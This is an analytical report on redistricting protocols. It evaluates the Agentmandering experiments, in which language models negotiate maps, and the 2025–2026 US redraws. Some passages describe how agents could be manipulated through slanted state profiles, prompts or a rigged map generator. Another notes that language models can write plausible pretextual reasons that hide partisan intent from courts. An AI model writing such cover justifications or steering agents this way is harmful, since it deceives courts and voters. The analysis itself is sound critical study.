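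Each party did better as the combiner in Texas, California and Florida. The procedure also worked well for state legislatures. In North Carolina's senate, 26 of the 50 seats depended on which party drew the map when one party drew it alone, but only two depended on which party was the definer under the procedure.

One-party maps from a computer search are more extreme than most real ones, so Define-Combine should also be compared with the maps that states adopted after the 2020 census. Palmer and colleagues did this for competitive states, using partisan bias, which measures how far a party's share of seats would be from half if the vote were tied. Maps drawn by legislatures had an average bias of 10.4 percent, against 6.0 percent for Define-Combine in the same states. But in states where independent commissions drew the maps, Define-Combine produced more bias than they did (9.1 percent against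 6.1), as it did where courts and their appointed experts drew them (7.4 percent against 4.7). These comparisons are rough, because the simulated parties faced fewer legal constraints than real mapmakers and tried only to win seats. They suggest that Define-Combine would help most in states where a legislature draws the map, and that a state with a good commission has little reason to switch.

### Do the assumptions hold?

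All these protocols are for two parties, so a third party would have no turn. This may be a minor problem in the United States, but it would be serious in most countries with coalition governments. The protocols also depend on the two parties being opponents. If both want to protect their sitting members, the rules allow one to draw safe districts for the other's incumbents and expect the same in return.

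Even without such a bargain, I-cut-you-freeze tends to produce uncompetitive districts, an objection that *Abating Gerrymandering by Mandating Fairness* (Benadè and Procaccia, 2020) mentions. This happens because the weaker party's best strategy is to draw some districts that contain only its rival's voters. When the rival freezes one of these districts, it wins the seat but uses far more of its voters than it needed. Pegden and colleagues acknowledge that real neighbourhoods are too mixed for anyone to draw such districts perfectly.

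The theorems about seats also assume that both parties know how everyone will vote, and that winning a district with 50.1 percent of the vote is as good as winning it with 60. A real party would want a safer margin. Palmer and colleagues tested their procedure on other electorates, including one in which the national vote was tied, and the choice of definer still affected only 45 seats, whereas the choice of which party draws the map alone affected 208. They drew new maps for each electorate, so the results suggest that the procedure works under different voting patterns, but don't show whether a map that is fair in one election will still be fair eight years later.

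A party also has to make the right moves to get its guaranteed share. In the example with 15 voters, Red would have won nothing if it had begun by putting two of its voters in each district. Blue would have frozen one of those districts and again put two Red voters in each of the other two.

Real maps can be drawn in too many ways for anyone to calculate perfect play. Palmer and colleagues used a search that repeatedly makes small batches of changes to a map and keeps the best result. For one-party maps, it tried up to 200,000 plans for each party in each state. For Define-Combine, it tried about 40,000 sets of pieces and looked for the combiner's best reply to each. In an earlier version of their work, they sampled maps at random and found smaller gains for the parties under both methods, so a better search might find larger ones. A party with a better partisan agent could therefore gain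 an advantage under a protocol that is fair between equally skilled players. Li and colleagues had language models play both sides of I-cut-you-freeze, and the next section describes the results.

### Testing the map instead

Benadè, Procaccia and Tucker-Foltz object in *You Can Have Your Cake and Redistrict It Too* that the parties may not need to play a game at all if people can measure a map's fairness objectively. The objection carries some weight because Procaccia helped design one such game, I-cut-you-freeze. The three would let the state choose any lawful map, such as the most compact one, provided that it passes a fairness test.

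Their test is the geometric target, which comes from Landau and Su. A party's target is the average of the most and the fewest seats it could win under any lawful map, rounded down. This is what the party could expect if a coin toss decided which party drew the whole map. In Pennsylvania, which then had 18 seats, the best map for Democrats that Benadè and colleagues considered gave them nine seats and the worst gave them five, so the Democrats' target was seven. The map that the state's supreme court struck down in 2018 gave them five.

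The target accounts for where voters live. Republicans won about 32 percent of the vote in Massachusetts in 2016, and a proportional rule would give them three of the nine seats. But their target is zero, because their voters are spread so evenly that no lawful map would give them a seat.

Benadè and colleagues also allow the parties to disagree about how people will vote. They proved that some map always meets both parties' targets, even if each party judges it by its own data. The proof treats the state as a line along which the two parties' supporters live mixed together, and it does not require districts to be connected. To test the result in practice, they generated 50,000 maps for each of six states and always found some that met both targets, even when one party overstated or understated its support by up to 50 percent. When the parties agreed on the data, requiring a map to meet both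 targets lowered the best compactness score by no more than 3 percent and reduced the number of competitive districts only in Texas, by one.

The test and the Define-Combine Procedure would often lead to similar results. In the simulations by Palmer and colleagues, the midpoint between the two one-party maps of North Carolina is six Democratic seats, and Define-Combine gives five or seven. In Pennsylvania the midpoint is eight, and Define-Combine gives seven or eight. In practice, a protocol such as Define-Combine needs someone to enforce the turns, while the test needs someone to establish the most extreme lawful maps beforehand. Benadè and colleagues suggest that each party submit its own best map. The parties would then still compete to some extent, because a party that finds a more extreme map can raise its own target and lower its rival's. A target is also only a minimum number of seats,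 so a legislature that meets it can still draw districts to protect its favourite members. That freedom may make the test easier to enact.

### Why would a majority agree?

No state appears to have adopted any of these protocols. Palmer and colleagues reported that neither I-cut-you-freeze nor the older proposal to split the state in two had been adopted anywhere. Their own procedure, Define-Combine, is simpler and easier to predict, but it faces the same political obstacle because the party in control would usually have to vote to give up its advantage. By their count, 31 states leave congressional maps entirely to the legislature, though four of those have only one seat. In the North Carolina simulation, Republicans could win 13 of the 14 seats by drawing the map alone, and would lose four or six of them under Define-Combine.

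Voters could impose a protocol through a ballot initiative, but only 24 states have that process, and eight of them already use independent commissions. A party may also support the idea in principle but refuse to go first while its rival draws maps alone in other states, as California's response to Texas in 2025 suggests.

A majority that expects to lose the next election has more reason to agree to a protocol, since it would protect them once they are in the minority. Protocols are also promising where neither party can draw the map alone. Idaho and Washington have commissions with equal numbers from each party, and Palmer and colleagues suggest that an existing commission could use Define-Combine to produce its map. In Montana, the parties disagreed about whether to create one competitive district or two safe Republican ones, and Liang and Amenta point out that the decision was left to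 one independent chair. A protocol could replace that person's judgement with a coin toss over who moves first. To last, it would probably have to be in the state constitution, because a later majority could repeal an ordinary law before the next redistricting.

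## What happened when language models played both parties in redistricting?

Nobody can calculate perfect play on a real map, so parties that adopted I-cut-you-freeze would need players with good judgement. Li and colleagues used language models as the players in their system, Agentmandering, with one agent for each party.

Agentmandering also makes one important change to the original protocol, designed by Pegden and colleagues, in which each party draws its own maps. A separate program called the candidate generator draws them instead, and the agents can only choose among the maps it offers.

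### How the game works

Each agent starts with the partisan prompt described earlier and a profile of the state. The prompt also explains the usual redistricting methods, such as packing, cracking and defending urban strongholds. The profile covers the urban-rural divide, suburban trends, the population's racial make-up and past election results, and lists strategic considerations for both parties.

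Each round then has four steps:

1. The generator draws 100 lawful maps of the territory that does not yet belong to a final district.
2. One agent chooses the map it prefers.
3. The other agent freezes one district on that map.
4. The agents swap roles for the next round.

An agent must freeze a district when its turn comes, even if it dislikes every option.

The generator is an existing program called ReCom (short for "recombination"), which does not take into account how people vote. It merges two neighbouring districts, links the precincts in the merged area into a random tree (a network without loops), and cuts one link to form two new districts with nearly equal populations. After many repetitions, the map looks quite different from the original.

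A state with seven districts, such as Alabama, needs seven rounds and therefore 700 candidate maps per game. In the main experiment, Li and colleagues ran ten games in each state, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing both sides. They set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it give its most probable answer. A game took 22 seconds for North Carolina's 14 districts and about two minutes for California's 52.

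### Results in seven swing states

For comparison, four programs drew complete maps at random without negotiation. They were ReCom itself; Merge-Split, which extends ReCom; Flip, which moves one precinct at a time across a district border; and SMC, which builds maps from scratch. Each program drew as many maps as Agentmandering had used as candidates, which would be 7,000 for ten games in Alabama. Li and colleagues also scored each state's enacted map.

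One experiment replaced the agents with simple rules to test whether language models were needed. Under the partisan rule, each side chose the map that most favored its party and froze the district that helped it most. Two other rules ignored party and used equal population or compact shape instead.

The main fairness measure in these tests is Unfairness, Li and colleagues' term for the share of residents whose preferred party lost in their own district. A lower score is supposed to be better. The table gives the scores as percentages.

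| State | Random maps (ReCom) | Enacted map | Partisan rule | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 42.7 | 42.4 | 41.5 | 40.3 |
| Georgia | 36.7 | 35.6 | 35.0 | 34.9 |
| Michigan | 41.9 | 41.0 | 39.6 | 39.6 |
| North Carolina | 41.9 | 41.5 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Nevada | 43.9 | 42.9 | 44.1 | 43.0 |
| Pennsylvania | 36.6 | 36.1 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
| Wisconsin | 42.1 | 39.6 | 39.9 | 39.3 |

The language models' maps scored lower than the random maps in all seven states, by 0.9 to 2.8 percentage points, and lower than the enacted maps in every state except Nevada. Their districts had the most equal populations in five of the seven states, though they were usually a little less compact than the random ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the negotiation produces fairer maps, and that using language models leads to better strategic decisions than using rules.

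The comparison with enacted maps needs some caution. In the same results, the enacted districts' populations differ from the ideal by an average of 3 to 10 percent, depending on the state. Congressional districts must have nearly equal populations, so these figures can hardly describe maps adopted after the 2020 census. Li and colleagues may have used older district lines or rough population data.

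The partisan rule did almost as well as the language models, which also weakens the claim about strategic decisions. In Georgia, Michigan, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, their scores were within 0.3 points of each other. The language models beat the rule by 1.1 points in Nevada, but in a separate test of the order of play they scored 44.1 percent there, the same as the rule. The two rules that ignored party mostly scored within about a point of the random maps. Partisan selection seems to have lowered Unfairness, and a one-line instruction to be partisan seems to have achieved most of the effect.

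Li and colleagues then repeated the games with eight other models: GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7, Llama 3, Qwen3 and a model from Mistral. In each game, the same model played both parties. Within each state, the nine models' scores differed by at most 1.2 points. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a state could replace one model with another without making the maps less fair.

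### Can these measures detect a gerrymander?

Partisan choices produced fairer maps than neutral choices did, which is odd. This may be because of what the scores measure, as a small example can show.

Suppose a state has 300 Blue voters and 200 Red ones, in five districts of 100. Here are two possible maps:

| | Blue voters in each district | Seats | Unfairness | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map N | 80, 70, 60, 45, 45 | Blue 3, Red 2 | 36% | 0.2 |
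| Map G | 100, 100, 34, 33, 33 | Blue 2, Red 3 | 20% | 0.2 |

Map N gives Blue 60 percent of the seats for 60 percent of the vote. Map G is a gerrymander that packs 200 Blue voters into two districts and cracks the other 100 across three. It gives Red a majority of three seats with 40 percent of the vote. Red could not win more, because winning four seats would take at least 204 voters and Red has 200.

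Unfairness is nevertheless much lower on map G. On map N, 90 Red voters live in districts that Blue wins and 90 Blue voters live in districts that Red wins, so 180 of the 500 voters are on the losing side. On map G, the two packed districts have no losing voters, so the only ones are the 100 Blue voters in the other three. Packing can lower the unfairness score even when it makes the larger party lose its majority of seats.

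A map can also have a low score without being a gerrymander. A map with three all-Blue districts and two all-Red ones would have an Unfairness of zero and a perfectly proportional result. The score measures how one-sided the districts are, and one-sided districts can produce very different seat counts.

The second measure, Bias, doesn't distinguish the two maps either. Its formula contains no seats, although Li and colleagues describe it as a comparison of votes and seats. This makes it different from the partisan bias in the previous section, which does count seats. To calculate Bias, they double the Democratic share of the vote in each district, subtract one, and average the results. If every district casts the same number of votes, the average district share equals the statewide share. In the example, that share is 60 percent wherever the lines are drawn, so Bias is always 2 × 0.6 − 1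 = 0.2.

With real votes, Bias can vary between maps only because some districts cast more votes than others. In Arizona, for example, the four random programs all had an average Bias of 0.027. According to *Implications of Distance over Redistricting Maps* (2022), with votes like those of 2016, one map of North Carolina's 13 seats could give Democrats ten seats and another could give them three. Both maps would have the same Bias, apart from differences in turnout.

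Li and colleagues count it as a success that, in Wisconsin, only their system matched the enacted map in producing a positive Bias, which they read as favouring Democrats. But the sign mainly shows which party got more votes statewide, which mapmakers don't control. Some of the signs also look wrong. Joe Biden won Michigan by almost three points in 2020, yet every map of Michigan received a negative Bias. Turnout could explain this only if Democratic districts had cast considerably more votes than Republican ones, so the voting data may contain an error.

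### What does lower Unfairness mean on a real map?

Because districts have nearly equal populations, Unfairness is roughly 100 percent minus the average winner's share of the vote. A score of 42.1 percent for random maps of Wisconsin means the winning party received 57.9 percent of the vote in an average district. *Parameter Effects in ReCom Ensembles* (Tapp, Proebsting and Ramsay, 2025) reports almost the same figure, 58.03 percent, for its own random maps of Wisconsin's eight congressional districts. The language models' score of 39.3 percent means the average winner received 60.7 percent, so the negotiated seats were safer than those in the random maps.

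The protocol itself may lower Unfairness. As the previous section explained, the weaker party does best by offering some districts full of its rival's voters, which the rival then freezes. Each of these districts lowers Unfairness because it has few losers. This would explain why the partisan rule and the language models both reduced the score while the rules that ignored party did not. The Pennsylvania maps fit this account. Li and colleagues report that the Philadelphia area always became a compact cluster of urban districts, that the central and western countryside often formed safe Republican districts, and that the agents tended to choose or freeze these districts early.

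Some voters may like living in a safe district, since more of them get a representative from their own party. But safe districts make elections less competitive and seats harder to win back. Blue would need about 17 more voters to take one of Red's districts in map G, compared with six in map N. A measure that gives safe seats a higher score is therefore a poor guide for anyone worried about entrenchment.

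The original score, from *All Politics is Local* (Ko, Taylor and colleagues, 2022), counted losing voters only if they had what the paper calls a justified complaint, meaning that they could form a majority in some other lawful district. It would not count a few Republicans in a large Democratic city if no lawful district there could give their party a majority. Li and colleagues dropped this condition, so their score includes voters whom no mapmaker could help. Restoring it would not fix the example, because a mapmaker who could group voters freely could put any losing voter on either map in a district where their party has a majority. But Ko and colleagues proposed using their score alongside measures such as seat shares, which would have immediately shown the problem with map G.

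Better-known measures also have this weakness. Ratliff, Somersille and Veomett (2024), in *Don't Trust a Single Gerrymandering Metric*, examined four of them and found maps that gave one party an extreme number of seats while staying within reasonable limits on each measure. Ratliff and colleagues prefer to start from the number of districts each party wins. Li and colleagues do not use that number in any of their tests, although their program must have it for every finished map.

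### What does the low variance show?

The results varied strikingly little from one game to the next. In Arizona, Unfairness typically differed by only 0.04 percentage points, or about one resident in 2,800, compared with 0.9 points among ReCom's random maps. On some other measures, ReCom's maps varied more than a hundred times as much as the games did. Li and colleagues see this stability as a sign that there is less room for manipulation.

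Games played by simple rules instead of language models were just as stable, so Li and colleagues attribute the stability to the protocol rather than to the models.

Even so, the two spreads are not directly comparable, because ReCom's covers thousands of unselected maps, while Agentmandering's covers only maps that came out of repeated selection. Selection can make outcomes less varied and more predictable without making them fairer. For example, a Red mapmaker who looked at 100 random maps every day and kept the best one for Red would end up with rather similar maps that all favor Red.

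The small spread is also puzzling. The rule that picks the map with the most equal populations ignores votes, so if the generator offered new random maps in every game, Unfairness under this rule should vary about as much as it does among ordinary random maps. The games may have shared a starting map or the same sequence of random numbers. If so, the stability would mostly come from running the same program on the same input.

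Results varied far more between experiments than between games in the same experiment. In Nevada, the language models scored 43.0 percent in the main experiment and 44.1 percent in the order-of-play test, although games within each typically differed by 0.05 points or less. In Pennsylvania, the average compactness score was 0.042 in the main experiment and about 0.030 when Li and colleagues repeated the game up to 500 times to check stability. The average hardly changed between 10 games and 500, so something else evidently differed between the two experiments. The small spread within an experiment therefore understates how uncertain the results are.

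If the stability proved real, it would still be useful, because politicians could run a fast simulation to see what they would get from the protocol. The majority would also see exactly how many seats it would lose by agreeing.

### Does it matter who moves first or who has the better model?

Li and colleagues ran the game for every swing state with the Democrats choosing first and again with the Republicans choosing first. With 100 candidate maps, the order changed Unfairness by no more than 0.1 points. They conclude that neither order gives a systematic advantage.

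This does not follow, because the first player could gain a seat without any change in Unfairness. In theory, there is good reason to expect a first-player advantage in small states. *Utility Ghost* points out that under I-cut-you-freeze, whoever moves first in a state with two districts in effect draws the whole map, because freezing one district also fixes the other. New Hampshire, for instance, has seven possible maps if every county stays whole and the two districts' populations differ by less than 10 percent of the state's total. With the votes of the 2016 presidential election, six of these maps give each party one seat and the seventh gives both to the Democrats. If the Democrats moved first, they would choose the seventh. Agentmandering has the same structure, except that the first player can choose that map only if the generator offers it.

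The test of unequal models has a similar problem. Its results matter because stronger models got better prices in several of the market experiments described earlier. The published results cover five of the seven states. The table gives Unfairness in percent.

| Democrats' model | Republicans' model | Georgia | Pennsylvania | Michigan | Arizona | Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.82 | 34.94 | 39.94 | 40.86 | 43.90 |
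| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | 34.59 | 34.89 | 40.05 | 40.97 | 44.50 |
| GPT-5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34.22 | 34.82 | 38.66 | 39.92 | 43.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o-mini | 35.23 | 35.54 | 40.63 | 40.25 | 44.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34.92 | 34.94 | 40.11 | 40.13 | 45.61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 | 33.52 | 38.53 | 39.54 | 43.61 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are the strong models, and the other two are small and cheap. Unequal strength had no consistent effect on Unfairness. Li and colleagues conclude that fairness stays stable when the parties have unequal models, with Unfairness rising slightly when the gap is large. Their example is the fourth row, which has the highest scores in three of the five states. The third row also has a strong model playing a weak one, but its scores are lower in every state than those of both games between strong models.

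In both of the unequal games, the Democrats had the stronger model. A mirrored test would have repeated each game with the stronger model playing the Republicans. Li and colleagues did exchange sides in the games between equals. When the two weak models switched parties, in the last two rows, Unfairness fell by between 0.6 and 2.0 points, more than the increase of at most 0.7 points that Li and colleagues attribute to unequal strength. Which party used which model clearly affected the maps, but the Unfairness scores do not measure which party benefited.

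Li and colleagues also say that every pairing scored better than the enacted maps. In Nevada, this depends on using a score of 45.6 percent for the enacted map. In their main experiment, the same map scored 42.9 percent, which is better than all six pairings.

The experiments show that language models can play the game. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, games took about two minutes or less on average in every state with more than one district, and models from several other developers also completed games in the swing states. But the experiments do not show that the maps divide seats fairly, that the agents serve both parties equally well, or that a party with a weaker model would be safe. The theorems about I-cut-you-freeze do not prove these claims either, because they assume that each party can draw any map it likes.

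Better evidence would take little work to gather because Li and colleagues have published their code. Other researchers could count the seats on every finished map, swap the models and the order of play, and compare the results with random maps of the same state. They could also easily measure an agent's strategic skill by having it play against the partisan rule, first as one party and then as the other.

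### Who would control the game?

If a state adopted Agentmandering, the two parties would take turns, and neither could draw the map alone. Much of the power would belong to the people who set up the procedure.

The generator is the most important part, because the agents can only choose from the maps it produces. If all 100 candidates in every round were close copies of map G, even perfect play would end with a map close to G. Under the original protocol, Blue could respond to a bad map by drawing a better one on its turn, but in Agentmandering it can only pick the least bad candidate.

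Someone who wanted to fill the list with biased maps could use a method called short bursts. In *Voting Rights, Markov Chains, and Optimization by Short Bursts*, Cannon, Goldbloom-Helzner and colleagues (2020) had a program make a small number of random changes to a map, pick the most extreme map it had passed through, and start again from there. They used the method to look for maps with as many majority-minority districts as possible, and it worked better than a random search that favoured such maps at every step. Ratliff and colleagues used it to find as many seats as possible for one party. Each burst is an unbiased random walk, so the partisan bias comes only from choosing where to restart. The resulting maps would meet the usual legal requirements.

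Even a map generator that isn't rigged has settings that affect the parties differently. Tapp and colleagues compared 315 sets of 20,000 random maps across seven states. When they set ReCom to keep counties whole as far as possible, the average number of Democratic seats rose by 0.55 in Florida's congressional map and fell by 0.34 in Wisconsin's. A party could therefore demand this apparently neutral rule in one state and oppose it in another. These shifts in the average are small, and they may grow or shrink once agents start selecting maps. The county rule also raised the average winner's share in Wisconsin by 0.86 points, which would lower Unfairness by nearly a point without any negotiation. The allowed difference in population between districts had practically no effect, so the parties need not fight over that setting.

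*Complexity and Geometry of Sampling Connected Graph Partitions* (2019) also warns, in general terms, that under some conditions, being able to choose which kinds of map a program tends to draw would allow subtler manipulation of elections. Li and colleagues got similar results with a second generator, Flip, but they compared only Unfairness, Bias, compactness and population, so they could have missed a difference in seats.

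The number of candidate maps also matters. In Arizona, Unfairness was about 50 percent when the agents chose from 10 maps per round and about 40 percent when they chose from 50 or more. One reported figure for 10 maps is 50.2 percent, which should be impossible in a two-party contest because the losers in a district can't outnumber the winners. That part of the data needs checking before anyone uses it to decide how many maps to offer.

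The state profile is a less obvious source of influence. Both agents rely on it, and it includes strategic advice for both parties. Suppose an official writes in the profile that the suburbs are moving quickly towards the Democrats. The Democratic agent may then accept suburban districts with thin majorities, expecting them to become safer. If the trend has already stopped, the party will lose some of those seats. The official's optimistic sentence could be deliberate, but it would look like an ordinary error of judgement. Prompts could be used in the same way. An instruction to defend urban strongholds could lead the Democratic agent to use up its turns on seats the party would have won anyway, even though the instruction sounds loyal. Li and colleagues do not report any tests with altered profiles or prompts. As a precaution, each party could write its own.

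The parties would also fight over which model to use. In North Carolina, Unfairness was 39.4 percent when Gemini 2.5 Pro played both parties and 40.6 percent when Llama 3 did, a difference many times larger than the variation between games. A state that required both parties to use the same model would be making a political choice without knowing which party it helped.

Because a game takes 22 seconds, a party could rehearse North Carolina's redistricting a thousand times in about six hours. If it knew its rival's prompt and the random numbers that the generator would use, it could try different wordings of its own prompt until one reliably won an extra seat. Both parties should therefore have to submit their prompts before anyone draws the random numbers, preferably in public. The state could also partly restore the original protocol by letting each party add its own maps to the list of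 candidates, so that neither depends entirely on a generator that the other may control.

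## What can an agent add when one party draws the map alone?

When one party controls a state's legislature, it can usually pass a map without its rival's agreement, so a partisan agent has no opponent to bargain with. The agent can still compare possible maps for the party and help defend the one the party picks. It can negotiate only with the party's own politicians, who each want a district they can hold.

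### The redrawing of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 President Donald Trump pushed Texas Republicans to redraw their congressional map without waiting for the next census, and other states followed. Newsday reported before the 2026 election that Republicans hoped to gain up to 16 seats from new maps in eight states, while Democrats hoped for up to six from California and Utah. About two in five US residents lived in those ten states.

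Bisognano (2026), who heads the National Democratic Redistricting Committee, writes in *Election Shows that Democrats Destroyed Trump's Gerrymandering Scheme* that Republicans targeted five seats in Texas, four in Florida, two in Ohio and one each in North Carolina, Missouri, Alabama, Louisiana and Tennessee. California's Democrats responded to Texas with a map meant to gain them five seats, and more than 64 percent of voters approved it.

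The Texas plan used both of the mapmaker's usual techniques. The Texas Tribune (2025) gives the example of Hays County, south of Austin, where 52.1 percent of voters chose Kamala Harris in 2024. The plan cracked the county between two Republican districts. Around Houston and in North Texas, it packed Democrats into some districts so that Republicans could win the ones next door. North Carolina's Republicans already had a map that gave them ten of the state's 14 seats, and drew another to win an eleventh, as Trende (2026) recounts in *Did Re-Redistricting Actually Hurt Republicans?*

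The party in power did not freely choose to draw every new map. Ohio's constitution required a new one, and Utah's followed a successful lawsuit against the old map (Cameron 2026, *Why Republican redistricting flopped*). Courts also stopped two of the redraws. Missouri had to use its 2022 map, according to Loyola Law School (2026), which tracks redistricting cases. Virginia's Democrats wanted to turn their 6–5 majority in the state's congressional delegation into 10–1, but the state's supreme court blocked them over a procedural violation, according to Pirate Wires (2026).

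### What mapmakers have disclosed about AI

Paul Mitchell, who drew California's map, has given the most detailed account of using AI of any of these mapmakers. He told Wang that the mapmaker first talks with party leaders about which changes they would be comfortable with. Drawing California's map took three weeks, compared with up to six months in a normal redistricting.

A program that does this does not have to be a language model. The task sounds more like a comparison with an ensemble, a large set of maps that a computer draws without partisan data. Mitchell also said that nobody can get the perfect map just by asking an AI for it.

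Even less is known about Florida, where the governor's office would not say who helped draw the map. It could have come from a consultant with ordinary software, from a language model or from both.

No mapmaker appears to have publicly confirmed using a language model to draw or choose any of the new congressional maps. In Louisiana, a demographer with political clients tried Google's Gemini on the state's six districts but judged the result not good enough. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody used one, since mapmakers have little reason to say so. Staff would probably not think to mention minor uses either, such as asking a chatbot to tidy up a legislator's talking points.

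Press reports make the question harder to answer because they often use "AI" for both language models and map-sampling programs. A map-sampling program such as ReCom, the generator in Agentmandering, isn't trained. It follows fixed rules for dividing a state, and it produces maps rather than learning from them. Wang's article nevertheless says that redistricting algorithms train on millions of random maps, much as ChatGPT trains on text. It also says that AI can generate nearly all of the trillions of possible Texas maps within an hour, which would take almost 300 million maps a second even if there were only one trillion. In the same article, Tyler Simko, who helps develop such programs, describes comparing a map with thousands or tens of thousands of others.

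A language model can read a legislator's complaint and draft a reply, but it is poorly suited to producing 38 connected districts with equal populations by itself. A language model and a sampler work best together, with the agent instructing the sampler and interpreting its results. Parties that want an agent's help with a map will probably use this arrangement.

### Speed, cost and the number of drafts

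Samplers can already produce thousands of maps much faster than people can discuss them, so an agent would save time mainly on the steps before and after sampling. If a legislator asked whether a town could move to the neighbouring district, the agent could translate the request into settings for the sampler, compare the new maps with the old ones and report how much the change would hurt the party's chances in other districts. This might take the agent a few minutes, compared with a day for a consultant.

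The saving matters most when time is short. Alabama, Louisiana and Tennessee drew new maps after the Supreme Court's ruling on the Voting Rights Act in late April 2026 and had them in place for the November election. On that schedule, every extra round of drafts is valuable to the party, and the public has very little time to study the result. Still, an agent can't speed up a lawsuit or a ballot measure like California's.

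Cheaper mapmaking would change little in congressional redistricting, because a national party that wants to control the House of Representatives will pay for good mapmakers whatever they charge. It could matter more for county commissions, city councils and school boards. Many of these bodies also have districts, but few can afford a specialist. If cheap agents spread gerrymandering anywhere, it may well be to these places, where there are fewer journalists and lawyers to notice it.

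### Bargaining inside the party

A majority party that draws the map alone still needs its own members to agree on it. To win more seats, the party has to move some of its voters out of safe districts and into those it hopes to gain. This reduces the margins of the members who represent the safe districts, and the party may need their votes, or those of their allies, to pass the map.

They also ask for favours that have little to do with seats. Call the Map's *The House Always Wins* (2026) describes emails from September 2011, when Ohio's Republicans were finishing a new congressional map. At 9:28 on the night before the map was introduced, an aide to John Boehner, the Speaker of the House, asked to have the headquarters of Timken, a manufacturer in Canton, put in the district of another Republican, Jim Renacci. A mapmaker agreed eight minutes later.

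People can evidently handle one such request quickly. An agent would be more useful when thirty members make requests at once and some conflict. It could work out which requests fit on the same map and suggest trades, such as a military base for one member and a university town for another. But the members would need to know whom the agent serves. If the party's leaders run it, a member who tells it the smallest margin they would accept has in effect told the leaders, who may then draw a district with exactly that margin.

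### Writing the reasons

A party also has to explain its map to the public and often to a court. Mitchell told Wang that districts should follow natural boundaries such as highways, streams and mountains, and keep nearby populations together. But a mapmaker can believe in natural boundaries and still draw a particular line for another reason. In testimony to a Senate committee, Chamberlain (2026), a critic of California's map, objected that it put Modoc County, in the state's far north-east, in the same district as Sausalito, just across the Golden Gate Bridge from San Francisco. The testimony also quotes Mitchell as saying that a new Latino-majority district in Los Angeles was the first consideration.

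Language models can easily write neutral-sounding reasons for district lines. A party could choose a map for the seats it would win, then have an agent justify each line, citing a river in one place and a school district in another. Most places have so many overlapping boundaries that a respectable reason is nearly always available.

If an agent writes a long file of plausible reasons for a map, that file could matter in court where a state bans partisan maps. *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (Axios, 2026) reports that a Florida judge declined to block the state's new map because there was not enough proof that the mapmakers had the partisan intent that state law forbids. Such a file would make that intent even harder to prove. But opponents could also use agents to look for places where the map ignores principles that the mapmakers cite elsewhere.

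### When a gerrymander backfires

If a party draws a map that spreads its voters too thinly, it can lose seats it would otherwise have kept. Political analysts call such a map a dummymander. Before the election, Decision Desk HQ's *Don't be a dummy about 2026 gerrymandering* discussed whether Republicans had drawn any.

Suppose a state has 270 Red voters and 230 Blue ones, in five districts of 100. A cautious Red mapmaker puts 60 Red voters in each of four districts and the other 30 in the fifth, and wins four seats. A greedier one puts 54 in every district and wins all five. If five Red voters in every district then switch to Blue, Red still wins four seats on the cautious map, with 55 votes in each, but it wins no seats on the greedy map, where it has 49 votes in every district.

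Justice Elena Kagan wrote in a 2019 dissent, quoted by Wang, that dummymanders came from an era of guesswork and had become unlikely now that mapmakers have detailed data on voters. The 2026 election severely tested that view. Democrats won at least 257 House seats, their most since 2008. In Texas, Republicans gained only one of the five seats they targeted and lost two they already held (Hammann and Birenbaum, 2026, *Texas Republicans' gerrymander backfires as Democrats gain ground in U.S. House delegation*). In North Carolina, where Republicans had aimed for 11 of the 14 seats, they seemed to have kept four.

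Bisognano counts a net loss of 11 seats for Republicans in the eight states where they had hoped to gain 16. But this count compares the results with the seats the party held before the election, and the party was losing almost everywhere that year. It also includes a seat in Missouri, where the new map was not in use. To find out whether the maps backfired, analysts have to estimate how Republicans would have done with the same voters under the old maps.

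Rakich (2026) made this comparison for the news site Votebeat in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?* and found that Republicans won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps. The new maps helped them in Texas and Florida, while North Carolina's was "maybe a dummymander". A New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn't Really Backfire on Republicans* (2026), also found that only North Carolina's map seemed to have backfired, and only barely.

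For his estimates for individual states, Trende compared each new district's presidential margin in 2024 with its House margin in 2026. He then applied the state's median change, about 17.4 points in North Carolina, to the districts on an old map. The table shows the resulting change in seats for the party that the new map was supposed to help.

| State | Party | Hoped for | Actual change | Estimate with the old map |
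|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Republicans | +5 | −1 | −2 |
| Florida | Republicans | +4 | 0 | 0 to −2 |
| North Carolina | Republicans | +1 | −6 | −6 |
| California | Democrats | +5 | +5 | +4 or +5 |
| Utah | Democrats | +1 | +1 | up to +3 |

By this estimate, none of the Republican maps in the table lost the party any seats, and California's Democrats would have made most of their gains anyway. In Utah, a court replaced the Republican legislature's map with one that put Salt Lake City's Democrats in a single district, guaranteeing them one seat. Under the old lines, the swing against Republicans could have lost them three of the state's four seats, which might have made the old map the year's clearest dummymander.

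These figures are rough because votes were still being counted when Trende published them, and the method assumes that candidates and turnout would have been the same on either map. Trende concedes that incumbents may have done worse because their new districts included voters who did not know them. He has also drawn maps for Republicans, as Riccardi reports for the Associated Press. But Votebeat and the New York Times reached much the same conclusion, that the new maps helped Republicans overall, though by far less than the party had hoped.

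### Would an agent have drawn a better map?

The Texas map disappointed Republicans mainly because voters' preferences changed. Mesa (2026) reports in *Texas GOP's bet on Latinos may backfire* that four of the five targeted districts had Hispanic majorities. Hispanic voters in Texas had backed Joe Biden by 25 points in 2020 and Trump by one point in 2024. In an October 2026 poll, they preferred the Democratic Senate candidate by 30 points. The man who redrew the map told Birenbaum (2026) that the aim had been to make the seats "winnable under the right circumstances" (*How Texas Republicans' 2025 congressional gerrymander fell short*).

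An agent working from the 2024 results would probably have made the same bet. Comparing more drafts could even have made things worse. Every forecast is too optimistic about some districts, and a program that searches 100,000 maps for the most predicted seats will tend to pick maps whose predictions are most inflated by those errors.

A more careful agent would test each map against several elections. In *Did Mid-Decade Redistricting Make Congressional Districts Less Competitive?*, Rodden finds that, judged only by the 2024 presidential vote, the redraw reduced the number of competitive districts from two to none in Texas and from five to one in Florida. By Rodden's broader measure, the number rose from two to four in both states, so maps that look safe for the party that drew them when judged by the 2024 vote alone look risky.

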